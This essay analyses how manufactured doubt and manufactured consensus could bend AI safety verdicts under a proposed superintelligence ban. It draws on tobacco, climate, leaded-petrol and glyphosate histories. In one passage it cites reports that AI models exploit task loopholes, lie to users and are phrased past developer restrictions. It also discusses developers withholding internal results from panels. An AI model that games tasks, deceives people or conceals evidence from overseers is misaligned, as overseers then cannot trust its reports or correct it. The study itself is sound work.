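# Manufactured doubt and manufactured consensus as threats to AI safety certification

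## What a safety verdict is and who would want to bend it

A safety verdict is a formal judgement by a panel or an auditor on whether an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. Drug agencies and nuclear regulators issue similar verdicts, and some proposals for governing AI would forbid the most powerful systems until experts agreed that they were safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, began collecting signatures for a one-sentence proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that its development will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". The first signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey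 Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

The signatories did not say who would declare a scientific consensus, which scientists' agreement would count, or what share of them would have to agree for the consensus to be broad. Public buy-in can at least be measured with an opinion poll. The Institute's launch announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64 percent of Americans in one poll wanted no superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, so their support also depends on what scientists agree on.

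Critics attacked this clause at once. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* (2025). The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that he would have kept silent about a plain "never", but "until proven safe" worried him because he could not see how research would continue under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, answered that the sentence was common sense, not a detailed policy proposal. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, pointed out that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

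Those are fair defences of a petition, but they don't help whoever later has to run the procedure. Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe; he thinks people can only reduce the risk to a level worth accepting. If he is right, a safety verdict is a judgement about acceptable risk, made on incomplete evidence, and interested parties can influence it in ways they could not influence a proof.

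The word "consensus" is also flexible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) claims a broad consensus in the field that misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) poses a significant threat of catastrophe. It bases this partly on a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a ten percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI can outperform humans at every task. That is a minority, but the claim may still be right, since a person can put the risk at five percent and want governments to act on it. Someone with the opposite aim could defensibly cite the same survey as evidence that most experts put the risk below ten percent. Until somebody fixes the question and the people to be asked, whoever announces the consensus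 has considerable influence over what it is.

### What one draft treaty provides

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They believe that AI developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they quote the Statement and offer their draft agreement as an example of what its prohibition could look like in practice, so the draft is a natural place to look for the missing procedure.

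The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern it. A Coalition Technical Body below the Council can propose new thresholds and authorise exceptions, even above the cap, for activities that its Director-General deems safe. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The Council's own decisions, including amendments, need consensus, and the existing rules stand without it. Relaxing the limits therefore requires the consent of both the United States and China, which Scher and colleagues count as protection against short-term pressure.

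If inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A single government could therefore use its veto to let an emergency tightening expire, as well as to keep a limit from loosening. The drafters considered both dangers, and their notes also mention overzealous actors who might impose restrictions with little or no benefit.

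Scher and colleagues list separate conditions that "may" apply to lifting the whole regime, as opposed to moving a threshold. These include a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving problems and "an established consensus" that the methods for aligning superintelligence work. They leave the details open. The draft has no expert panel to establish that consensus, and no roster or voting rule for the experts. It does require states to decide by consensus, so in practice two governments would decide whether the scientists had agreed.

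### The parts of a verdict procedure

Any procedure that ends in a verdict has evidence, a group of people who vote, a voting rule and a default outcome, and anyone with a stake in the verdict can try to influence each of them.

The evidence is whatever the panel gets to see. Under the MIRI draft, anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data, and the technical body could test the finished model. A panel that reads only the developer's own safety report has much weaker evidence.

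The roster is the list of people entitled to sit or vote, together with the rules for joining and leaving it. Those rules include recusal, a member's withdrawal because of a conflict of interest. In the MIRI draft, for example, short-notice inspections of suspicious sites require inspectors approved by both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection. This keeps out spies and zealots, but it also lets the inspected state reject anyone it expects to be thorough.

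For voting rules, an earlier draft serves better. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of fifteen states and uses all the common rules:

- A simple majority is more than half the votes. If the council cannot reach consensus on a new training threshold within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides, which means eight if all fifteen vote.
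- A supermajority is a required share above one half. Exceptions for activities such as medical technology need two thirds of the council, or ten states.
- A veto rule lets a single member's objection stop a decision. No amendment to the main text takes effect if any state in the treaty votes against it.

The default, meaning what happens if the panel reaches no verdict, can matter more than the voting rule. Suppose a developer reports a planned training run between the two thresholds and the regulator does not reply. Under the earlier draft, the run is approved after thirty days, so an official who wanted to help the developer could simply not respond. The agency can also extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice. Under the MIRI draft, training cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors have each approved it in writing.

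### Manufactured doubt and manufactured consensus

A safety verdict can be wrong in two ways. False clearance is declaring a dangerous system safe, and false refusal is declining to declare a safe system safe. A promoter is a party that wants the system cleared regardless of the evidence, and a blocker is a party that wants clearance refused regardless of the evidence.

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party deliberately creates or magnifies beyond what the evidence warrants. Manufactured consensus is apparent expert agreement that comes from choosing, paying or removing experts, not from the evidence. Neither definition covers honest dissent or honest agreement. To an outsider, however, a panel that agrees because the evidence is overwhelming looks much like a panel that someone picked for its agreement.

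| What someone manufactures | What it could look like | Who gains | Error it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about danger | Every warning sign becomes a flaw in the test | Promoter | False clearance |
| Doubt about safety | Every good result leads to a demand for one more study | Blocker | False refusal |
| False agreement that a system is safe | A panel of people who already favoured release | Promoter | False clearance |
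| False agreement that a system is dangerous | A panel from which the system's defenders have disappeared | Blocker | False refusal |

A bent procedure can also produce a true verdict, since a promoter may be right that the system is safe. Even then, the verdict is not evidence of safety.

Whether a side gains more from manufacturing doubt or consensus depends on the default. If a product may stay on sale until experts agree that it is dangerous, its promoter needs only doubt. Tobacco companies were in this position because cigarettes were already on sale. The Statement calls for the reverse default, a ban that stands until experts agree on safety. Doubt then helps the blocker, who only has to prevent agreement, while the promoter has the harder job of producing it. The promoter could still use doubt, for instance to discredit objectors, but would gain more from influencing which experts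 are counted. The lessons from tobacco therefore apply to a consensus-based ban, but with the sides partly reversed.

The two errors also differ in how easily they can be detected. Harm may reveal a false clearance, though perhaps too late to matter, since Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure. After a false refusal, the system never runs, so nobody finds out that it would have been harmless or records the cures and savings it would have brought. Scher and colleagues list forgone benefits first among the drawbacks of their own plan.

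### Who would gain from which answer

A motive to bend a safety verdict is not evidence that a party has tried to. But a certification procedure has to withstand attempts by any party with a motive, and in AI different parties have motives to bend the verdict in different directions.

The developer has the plainest motive to seek clearance, because it has spent the money on training before the panel meets and earns little back until the system is on sale. Its investors share that interest and usually know less about the system. A false clearance could also hurt both of them, since a disaster could bring lawsuits or put the company out of business, and this restrains them to the extent that they expect to be around to pay. A rival company gains time if the panel refuses a competitor's system. But if the rival builds its own systems in the same way, the refusal sets a precedent against it,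 so it may prefer a refusal on narrow grounds. An incumbent with a cleared product promotes its own system, but also has an interest in blocking new ones through tests so expensive that newcomers cannot afford them.

Governments in a race want their own country's systems cleared and the other country's refused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government with so short a lead has a reason to want its own country's systems approved quickly. The MIRI draft gives vetoes only to the two governments with the strongest motives of this kind.

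A campaign group that has raised money and recruited members by warning of a danger loses some of its purpose if a panel finds that the danger has passed. A group of patients waiting for AI-designed drugs would lean toward a finding of safety. Some individuals' reputations also depend on the verdict, including those of a researcher who has predicted catastrophe for twenty years, another who has ridiculed the prediction for as long, and the inventor of the safety method on which a clearance would rest. None of these interests has to involve a payment, so a conflict-of-interest form that covers only shares and consulting fees will miss them.

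### Why AI verdicts are exposed

Many fields reach decent verdicts despite having interested parties, but pressure on an AI verdict would be harder to detect than in most of them. The first reason is that the developer holds most of the evidence. It trains the model, runs most of the tests and decides what to publish. When Scher and colleagues charted the computation behind well-known models, they had confident estimates for only some of them because public data was lacking.

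Full access would only partly solve this problem. Automated training sets the hundreds of billions of numbers, or more, that determine a model's behaviour. Researchers can sometimes link particular features of those numbers to particular inputs or outputs, but Scher and colleagues judge that nobody can say with any certainty why a model made a given choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Nor can anyone confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so their draft limits computation, although they would have preferred to limit capability. A panel that had read every file would still have to guess how a model will behave, and the developer could make a better-informed guess.

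Few people are in a position to challenge a safety verdict. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, extrapolating from the 2,708 contributors credited on six major models, and they think the group critical to frontier development numbers in the hundreds. Their aim was to see whether inspectors could keep track of researchers under a ban. Judging a model's safety takes different skills from building it, and about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, so the pool of useful judges is surely wider than the core group. Still, many of the people with the deepest knowledge work for developers. A recusal rule strict enough to keep out people whose employer wants the system approved would also exclude many of those who understand it best.

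The last weakness is the lack of a track record. A drug agency can compare its past approvals with decades of reports on side effects, so an adviser who is repeatedly wrong eventually looks bad. No comparable record exists for systems more capable than any yet built. Scher and colleagues reason from smaller failures. Users can still phrase requests so that models produce what their developers tried to prevent, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. They argue that if developers cannot fix these problems, they will not fix harder ones in stronger systems. The argument has some force, but it is an extrapolation, and a promoter can answer with another, that each generation of models has taught its makers how to handle the next. With no past cases to settle which is right, an adviser who shades a verdict runs little risk of exposure, and an honest one who resists the pressure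 may never be able to show that she was right.

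## What company documents show about manufactured doubt in tobacco and climate

Calling a doubt manufactured is a claim about what its maker knew, which outsiders can rarely check. Tobacco is the major exception, because whistleblowers and lawsuits brought tens of millions of pages of cigarette manufacturers' private papers into public archives. Historians can use them to compare what executives told the public with what they told one another. Research on these papers began to appear in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. Fewer company documents are available on climate, but they include numerical forecasts that anyone can compare with later temperatures.

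### The cigarette makers' campaign

By 1953 British and American researchers had found that lung cancer patients were more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers, and an American team had produced tumours by painting cigarette tar on mice. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in mid-December that year because they feared for the industry's existence. They turned to Hill & Knowlton, which Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* calls the most influential public relations firm in the country at the time, with clients in steel, oil and aircraft.

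The firm's president, John Hill, thought that a flat denial would not convince anyone and concluded that the companies should become a major sponsor of medical research. In a passage quoted in PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*, Brandt writes that sponsorship appealed because it implied that the existing studies were inadequate and made the companies look like committed participants in the science. On 24 December the firm sent the executives a memo with suggested questions, some of which the Los Angeles Times (1994) reprinted. One was about the smoking habits of long-lived public leaders, though a study of people who had lived long could not have shown how many smokers died young. Another was about which illnesses people had wrongly blamed on tobacco over the centuries.

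In early January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers with a combined circulation of 43 million. They claimed that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on one, that nobody had proof that cigarettes were a cause, and that the statistics linking smoking to the disease could implicate many other aspects of modern life. The new Tobacco Industry Research Committee promised a research director of "unimpeachable integrity" and an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry". But Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, as Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* notes. The committee had $1.2 million for its first year and the support of 23 of the firm's employees. Much of the research it funded was respectable work in immunology, genetics and virology,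 but little of it addressed whether smoking kills.

The advertisement's claim that the authorities disagreed was defensible in January 1954. Kessler (2006), the federal judge who later tried the companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But Kessler also found that the companies privately recognised the growing evidence before 1964 while jointly denying it in public. They continued to dispute the link for decades after 1964.

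The best-known line in the archive, "Doubt is our product," comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson marketing proposal, which described doubt as the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. One firm's proposal can't establish what a whole industry intended. The Operation Berkshire papers are better evidence of the industry's intent because they record several companies agreeing on a position.

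Francey and Chapman (2000) reconstructed that agreement from the archives in *Operation Berkshire*. In December 1976 the chairman of Imperial Tobacco in Britain telephoned the president of Philip Morris International and proposed a discreet meeting. He wanted the companies to agree on a limit on voluntary concessions, because he feared that governments would force concessions from them one company at a time. Senior executives met in June 1977 at Shockerwick House, near Bath, with a false press statement ready. In their position paper, which British American Tobacco and Philip Morris had drafted, the companies refused to accept as proven that smoking causes disease and called causation "controversial and unresolved".

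Not all of the companies' own scientists believed this. At a working party in July, the three delegates from British companies accepted that smoking directly caused a number of diseases, the delegates from Philip Morris and R. J. Reynolds disputed it, and two others were indifferent. The group's report still essentially followed the position of the Philip Morris and R. J. Reynolds delegates. The following March, notes from a British American Tobacco research conference in Sydney recorded that the case against smoking had "long ceased to be an area for scientific controversy". By 1981 there were 28 national manufacturers' associations, which the companies used to keep the controversy going abroad.

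Second-hand smoke was a new threat to the tobacco industry because it undermined the argument that smokers harmed only themselves. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out to assess the risk, Philip Morris pursued what it called a "sand in the gears" strategy of political and administrative obstruction. Landman and Glantz (2009) write that these tactics delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. After the EPA classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer in humans, Philip Morris and the public relations firm APCO created a group called The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. APCO planned it as a credible source for reporters who questioned scientific studies and made it look like a national grassroots movement. To hide its purpose, the group also attacked research on unrelated subjects, including global warming.

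### The judgment of 2006

The US government sued the companies in 1999 under a racketeering law written for organised crime. The companies argued at trial that they had meant and kept their 1954 pledges. Kessler disagreed, and ruled that they had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in "most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged. In her general findings, which the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids reproduces, she wrote that they had known many of the facts for at least fifty years and denied them to the public, the government and the public health community. She also described research that executives and lawyers had directed together, including projects to develop expert witnesses.

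In a later opinion in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia lists the subjects on which it ordered corrections. They include the health effects of smoking, its addictiveness, the false reassurance of "light" cigarettes and the design of cigarettes to deliver nicotine. In 2009 an appeals court upheld the liability of every defendant except two industry bodies that no longer existed, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*.

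The judgment made the companies pay little for their past wrongdoing. The government had first sought $280 billion in past profits. But appeal judges ruled in 2005 that the law did not allow it to collect for past wrongdoing, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, the corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, more than sixty years after the Frank Statement. A penalty that late would do little to deter a developer deciding today whether to mislead a safety panel.

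### How the techniques work

This history includes several techniques, and a panel would need a different defence against each. The mildest is calling for more research. This sounds responsible because more research would nearly always teach something, and the maker loses nothing from the delay while the product stays on sale. The request becomes suspect when the person making it never names a result that would settle the matter, or pays for studies that could not affect it. Where a ban is the default, the same request would help someone trying to keep the product off the market.

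A company can also fund research into other causes of a disease. One of the three working parties that came out of the Shockerwick meeting was to study "other possible causes of alleged smoking related diseases". Trinity College's *Fake News* gives the example of Theodore Sterling, a mathematician who in 1978 published a paper on whether smoking kills workers or working kills smokers. Workplace dust and fumes do cause lung disease, so such research can be sound. It misleads because readers tend to assume that each new cause reduces the share of blame that belongs to cigarettes. The British American Tobacco researchers in Sydney saw "particularly little value" in re-establishing that some diseases have several causes. Such research could still help a company in court, where a smoker has to show what caused his own cancer.

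Selective sharing means passing on only the genuine findings that favour one side. In April 1954 the research committee issued a booklet quoting 36 scientists who questioned the case against smoking. Even if every quotation was accurate and every scientist sincere, a reader could not tell from the booklet whether forty or four thousand scientists disagreed with them. The tactic needs no fraud by the researchers, and philosophers have since simulated its use on communities of honest researchers.

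Withholding internal results does more damage than leaving published studies out of a booklet. A diligent reader can still find the published studies, but the company may be the only one that has the internal results. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts how the cigarette makers concealed evidence about the toxicity of their products and the addictiveness of nicotine. An AI developer could easily conceal internal results in the same way.

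The last technique is to demand proof that no study could give. At the working party of July 1977, the delegates from Philip Morris and R. J. Reynolds argued that a statistical association could not, "on principle", establish a cause. To meet their objection, an experiment would have had to assign thousands of people to smoke for decades, which no ethical researcher would do. The demand continued after the original campaign ended. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (2023) describes how a grantee of that foundation, which Philip Morris International had funded, argued before a New Zealand parliamentary committee against banning smoking in cars. He said that studies had not proven that exposure to smoke in a car causes disease. That may be strictly true, because hardly anyone breathes second-hand smoke only in cars.

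Philip Morris also tried to get an impossible standard of proof adopted in epidemiology. *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) traces the company's campaign for guidelines under which epidemiologists would give little weight to any exposure that less than doubled a risk. In the American studies that the EPA pooled, living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by about 19 percent. Under the proposed guidelines, that finding would hardly have counted, however many people died of the effect. In AI, a promoter could insist on seeing an actual catastrophe before accepting that a system is dangerous, and a blocker could insist on proof that it will never misbehave.

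### Climate: a plan and a set of forecasts

In April 1998, four months after governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a team that the American Petroleum Institute had convened drafted a *Global Climate Science Communications Plan*. The institute is the US oil industry's main trade association. The team included people from Exxon, Chevron and the electricity company Southern Company, as well as Steven Milloy of The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which Philip Morris had set up. Someone leaked the draft, and the *New York Times* reported on it within weeks.

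The planners wrote that they would achieve victory when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and those uncertainties became part of the "conventional wisdom". They proposed to recruit and train five independent scientists who had not been prominent in the debate and present them to journalists. They planned to measure progress by, for example, the share of news articles that raised questions about climate science and the number of radio appearances.

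In 1998, scientists still disagreed about how much warming to expect, and the UN's climate panel had said only three years earlier that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence. Anyone could honestly have stressed this uncertainty. But the planners fixed their message before recruiting the scientists, and none of their measures of success depended on whether the message was true. The draft is good evidence of what the planners wanted, but it can't establish how much of the plan anyone carried out.

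The best evidence of what ExxonMobil knew comes from *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023). They collected every available projection of global temperature made between 1977 and 2003 from 32 internal company documents and 72 scientific papers that company scientists had written or co-written. They digitised the graphs and compared the projected warming with the warming later recorded. Because a forecaster who understands the climate can still get the temperature wrong by misjudging future emissions, they also made a comparison that adjusted for the difference between the assumed and actual build-up of greenhouse gases.

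Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were consistent with later observations, depending on the comparison. On average, the company's scientists had projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade. Supran and his co-authors also computed a skill score, which is 100 percent for a perfect forecast and zero for a forecast of no warming. The company's projections averaged 72 percent, compared with 38 to 66 percent for the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. In 1999, ExxonMobil's chief executive dismissed climate projections as the product of unproven models or sheer speculation.

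Exxon's scientists could not be certain of the forecasts that later turned out well, and they discussed the uncertainties at the time. Some of the projections reproduced outside work, so Exxon mostly knew what academic climate scientists knew, and it published much of its research in journals. The case therefore rests less on hidden data than on the company telling different audiences different things. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) measured this difference. Of the documents that took a position, about 80 percent of the internal ones and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that humans were warming the climate, but only 12 percent of the company's newspaper advertorials did, and 81 percent of the advertorials expressed doubt. ExxonMobil has rejected the conclusion that it misled the public.

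### What such documents can establish

Internal company documents can show what people knew and intended, which are the hardest things to prove in any accusation of manufactured doubt. The tobacco documents are unusually strong evidence of both because they come from several companies and record internal disagreement, and because a judge weighed them after a trial in which the companies could contest them.

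The documents are much weaker evidence of how far the campaigns changed the outcome. Francey and Chapman conclude that the Berkshire conspiracy "greatly retarded" tobacco control worldwide, but they don't estimate the delay. Americans bought 369 billion cigarettes in 1954 and 488 billion in 1961. One would expect that rise if the Frank Statement had worked, but also for an addictive product in a growing economy. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would want a similar country that the campaign had not reached, and there were few candidates because associations existed in 28 countries by 1981. Landman and Glantz's figure of two and a half years is a rare attempt to estimate a delay. It is plausible because it concerns one document at one agency, but it still assumes that the agency would otherwise have finished on time. Glantz was also a party to the dispute, since the industry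 had attacked his research on second-hand smoke.

The archive is also a biased sample. Tobacco papers became public largely through lawsuits, which people bring against companies that have money and injured customers. The climate papers came from leaks, journalists and archives, which have their own selection biases. If a company privately doubted a danger, said so in public and turned out to be right, nobody had much reason to go through its files. Researchers also select which documents to study. Francey and Chapman found thousands of relevant documents, more than they had time to read, and both were involved in a lawsuit against the industry when they published.

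The record is almost entirely about people promoting a product, and this gap also matters for AI verdicts. A European Environment Agency chapter on second-hand smoke attributes it to the expense of sponsoring, publishing and criticising research, which one would expect companies to do more than public health groups. That is probably right, but courts have seldom forced a campaign group or government department to release documents on the scale required of the cigarette makers. We therefore can't tell from this evidence how common manufactured doubt is among people who want a product refused.

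### Honest dissent and its imitation

The most serious objection to the idea of manufactured doubt is that it gives a majority a way to dismiss its critics. Someone who questions a finding about tobacco, climate or AI may be right, but an accusation of bad faith lets others avoid answering. *Warning* (Phillips, 2007) claims that this has happened in tobacco research. Phillips's journal had invited papers on organised political threats to epidemiology. He expected complaints about industry and government, but every submission concerned attacks by anti-smoking activists, and he added his own experience of them. Three stories from people who feel wronged can't show how common the problem is, and at least one of the researchers, James Enstrom, had taken tobacco industry money. Michael Siegel is harder to dismiss because he had long supported smoking bans. He objected that fellow campaigners exaggerated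 how quickly second-hand smoke can harm the heart.

The dispute over the EPA's report on second-hand smoke shows how good and bad criticism can get mixed together. The agency used a 90 percent confidence interval, a looser statistical standard than the customary 95 percent. It did so because it was testing only for an increase in risk, but an honest statistician could object. In 1998 a federal judge agreed with the industry's criticisms and struck down the report's main findings. A higher court overturned his decision in 2002 because he had lacked the power to review the report. It did not rule on the science. Philip Morris had an improper motive for attacking the report, but that doesn't affect whether 90 percent was good enough.

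Philosophers have tried to separate the two kinds of dissent without relying on motive. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, propose that dissent from a hypothesis harms the pursuit of knowledge if four conditions hold together:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards of the field.
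- The dissenters are unwilling to accept risks to producers, such as the loss from restricting a harmless product, and accept greater risks to the public instead.
- The producers' risks and the public's risks fall largely on different people.

The second condition is the easiest to picture. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt described industry-funded safety tests of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that acts like the hormone oestrogen. The researchers used a strain of rat known to be insensitive to oestrogen, so the tests could hardly have found an effect. The problem is clear even without the sponsor's private letters. Biddle and Leuschner worry that such research harms science even when no expert believes it, because researchers must spend time answering it and may become reluctant to report unwelcome results.

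De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that none of the proposed tests reliably identifies the dissent that deserves to be set aside. Motives are hard to discover, and people with bad motives can still raise valid objections. Scientists often disagree about the standards of their field, and some valuable dissent challenges those standards. Reasonable people also disagree about which consequences are severe and whose losses matter more, because these are questions of value. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also warn that efforts to suppress bad dissent can frighten honest critics and give the public a reason to distrust experts. They would instead work on making scientific institutions more trustworthy and openly debate the values behind policies.

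Judging by the tobacco evidence, they are right about motive but too pessimistic about standards. Establishing what the cigarette makers believed took a generation of lawsuits, and no panel deciding on a release could wait that long. But a panel can often recognise a rigged test from its design alone, as with the rats.

An AI safety panel would still have trouble applying Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. The first is easy to apply when a promoter disputes that a system is dangerous, because being wrong could be catastrophic. The second assumes established standards, and few standards for testing advanced AI are universally accepted. The fourth is unclear, because a catastrophe would also harm the developer's own staff and investors. The third makes the test one-sided, because Biddle and Leuschner devised their conditions for doubt that serves producers. A blocker who exaggerates a system's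 danger is not protecting producers at the public's expense, so a panel that used these conditions alone would miss a campaign of false alarms, even if the public lost a valuable medicine as a result.

The panel could instead leave motives aside and answer each objection on its merits. This protects honest critics, but it also lets a rich party file so many objections that the panel runs out of time. It would be more practical to ask every objector, whether promoter or blocker, which feasible result would settle the point, and to record the answer before anyone runs the test. Siegel could have named one, since his complaint concerned specific claims about the heart. The delegates of July 1977 would have struggled to do so, because they had ruled out statistical evidence in principle. A well-advised company would learn to name a study that takes ten years, so the panel would also have to judge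 how long it could wait.

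## How expert panels have been packed and friendly experts hired

The cigarette makers mostly stayed outside the expert panels and argued with them. An interested party can also choose who sits on a panel, pay the scientist everyone else consults, or write the review the panel will read. Officials as well as companies have used these methods, sometimes in the name of removing bias.

### Leaded petrol and its clearance

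The makers of leaded petrol, unlike the cigarette makers, needed an official verdict of safety, and they got one. Engineers at General Motors found in 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. In 1924 the company and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive. That October five men who had worked with the additive at a Standard Oil plant died, some after violent hallucinations, and dozens more fell ill. New York City and other places banned the fuel. In May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington.

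The conference lasted one day. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an apparent "gift of God" that the country should not give up out of fear. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, expected lead poisoning to develop so gradually that nearly every car would run on the fuel before the public noticed. The concentrated additive had clearly killed factory workers, but nobody had data on how decades of exhaust would affect people on the street. The delegates asked Cumming to appoint a committee that would report by the start of 1926.

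A promoter can get a favourable finding from an honest panel if the deadline is too short for the harm to appear. Nobody seems to have packed the committee on leaded petrol, whose seven members were respected scientists, most of them from universities. But they had about seven months to study a poison that builds up in the body over years. They examined 252 men in two Ohio cities, including drivers and garage workers who used the fuel and others who did not, and found no clear case of poisoning from it. They concluded that there were "no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel under proper regulation. They also warned that longer experience might show that small amounts of stored lead cause chronic disease, and they urged the government to keep investigating. Sales resumed in 1926, and the government left most of the research to the industry.

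The industry's researcher was Robert Kehoe, a young toxicologist in Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired in 1924 to investigate the workers' illnesses. He became Ethyl's medical director and ran a university laboratory funded by Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont. At the conference he had said that the industry would abandon the additive if someone showed that it actually endangered the public, but not on the basis of opinions. For the next four decades his laboratory produced most of the American research on lead in the human body, so the critics who had to prove the danger lacked the money and access to look for evidence. The geochemist Jerome Nriagu later called Kehoe's demand for proof the "show me the data" paradigm.

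Kehoe's measurements were real, but he mostly erred in what he compared them with. He found lead in the inhabitants of a Mexican village far from traffic and took this as a sign that the body normally contains some, but the villagers ate from lead-glazed dishes. He also held that adults were safe below 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, far above the levels at which later researchers found harm. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as people had before industry. Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. When the National Research Council assembled a panel on airborne lead a few years later, it left Patterson out.

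The United States began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, average blood lead there fell by 78 percent. Much of the fall was due to the reduction in petrol lead, though manufacturers were also removing lead from food cans. The clearance of 1926 had lasted about half a century, and for most of that time the leading authority on the question worked for the companies that sold the product.

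### The ghostwritten review of glyphosate

Kehoe was open about who employed him, but a company can get more from an expert whom readers assume to be independent. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review which concluded that the weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate, posed no health risk to humans in normal use. The named authors were Gary Williams of New York Medical College, Robert Kroes of Utrecht University and Ian Munro of the consulting firm Cantox. None of them worked for Monsanto, which made Roundup.

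In 2017 cancer patients suing Monsanto obtained and released some of its emails. In one from 2015, the company scientist William Heydens proposed saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto staff write it, while outside scientists would "just edit & sign their names so to speak". He recalled that Monsanto had done the same with the 2000 review. The review had thanked Heydens and several colleagues for scientific support. Monsanto's later owner, Bayer, maintains that this was adequate disclosure, but a reader would be unlikely to suspect from it that the people thanked had written the text. Williams's medical school investigated in 2017 and reported no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting.

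The review went unretracted for 25 years, including eight after the email became public. In 2025, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes traced its use and found that it was among the most cited 0.1 percent of papers on glyphosate and that government documents and Wikipedia articles relied on it. Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract it, and the editor did so late that year. He cited the undisclosed role of Monsanto's employees, possible undisclosed payments to the authors, and the review's dependence on the company's unpublished studies when other long-term studies were available.

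None of this shows that glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as a probable carcinogen in 2015, several regulators disagree, and both sides have plenty of other studies to cite. The damage was that a regulator who read Monsanto's submission and then found the same conclusion in a journal would have thought a second, independent group of experts had checked it. Every later author who cited the review made the agreement look wider. A safety panel could guard against this by asking who drafted each document and who held the data. Authors' declarations of payments would not have been enough here, because Heydens's email was about who did the writing.

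### When officials choose the panel

Lead also provides an early example of an official changing a committee's membership. In 2002 an advisory committee of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was expected to consider lowering the blood-lead level of concern for children, then 10 micrograms per decilitre. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, was entitled to choose his own advisers. He rejected several CDC staff nominees, including Bruce Lanphear, whose research had found harm below that level. His appointees included William Banner, who had been an expert witness for lead paint companies. The CDC kept the figure until 2012, when it introduced a lower one of 5. It gave reasons for waiting, such as the lack of effective treatments at low levels, so it is unclear whether different members would have changed the outcome.

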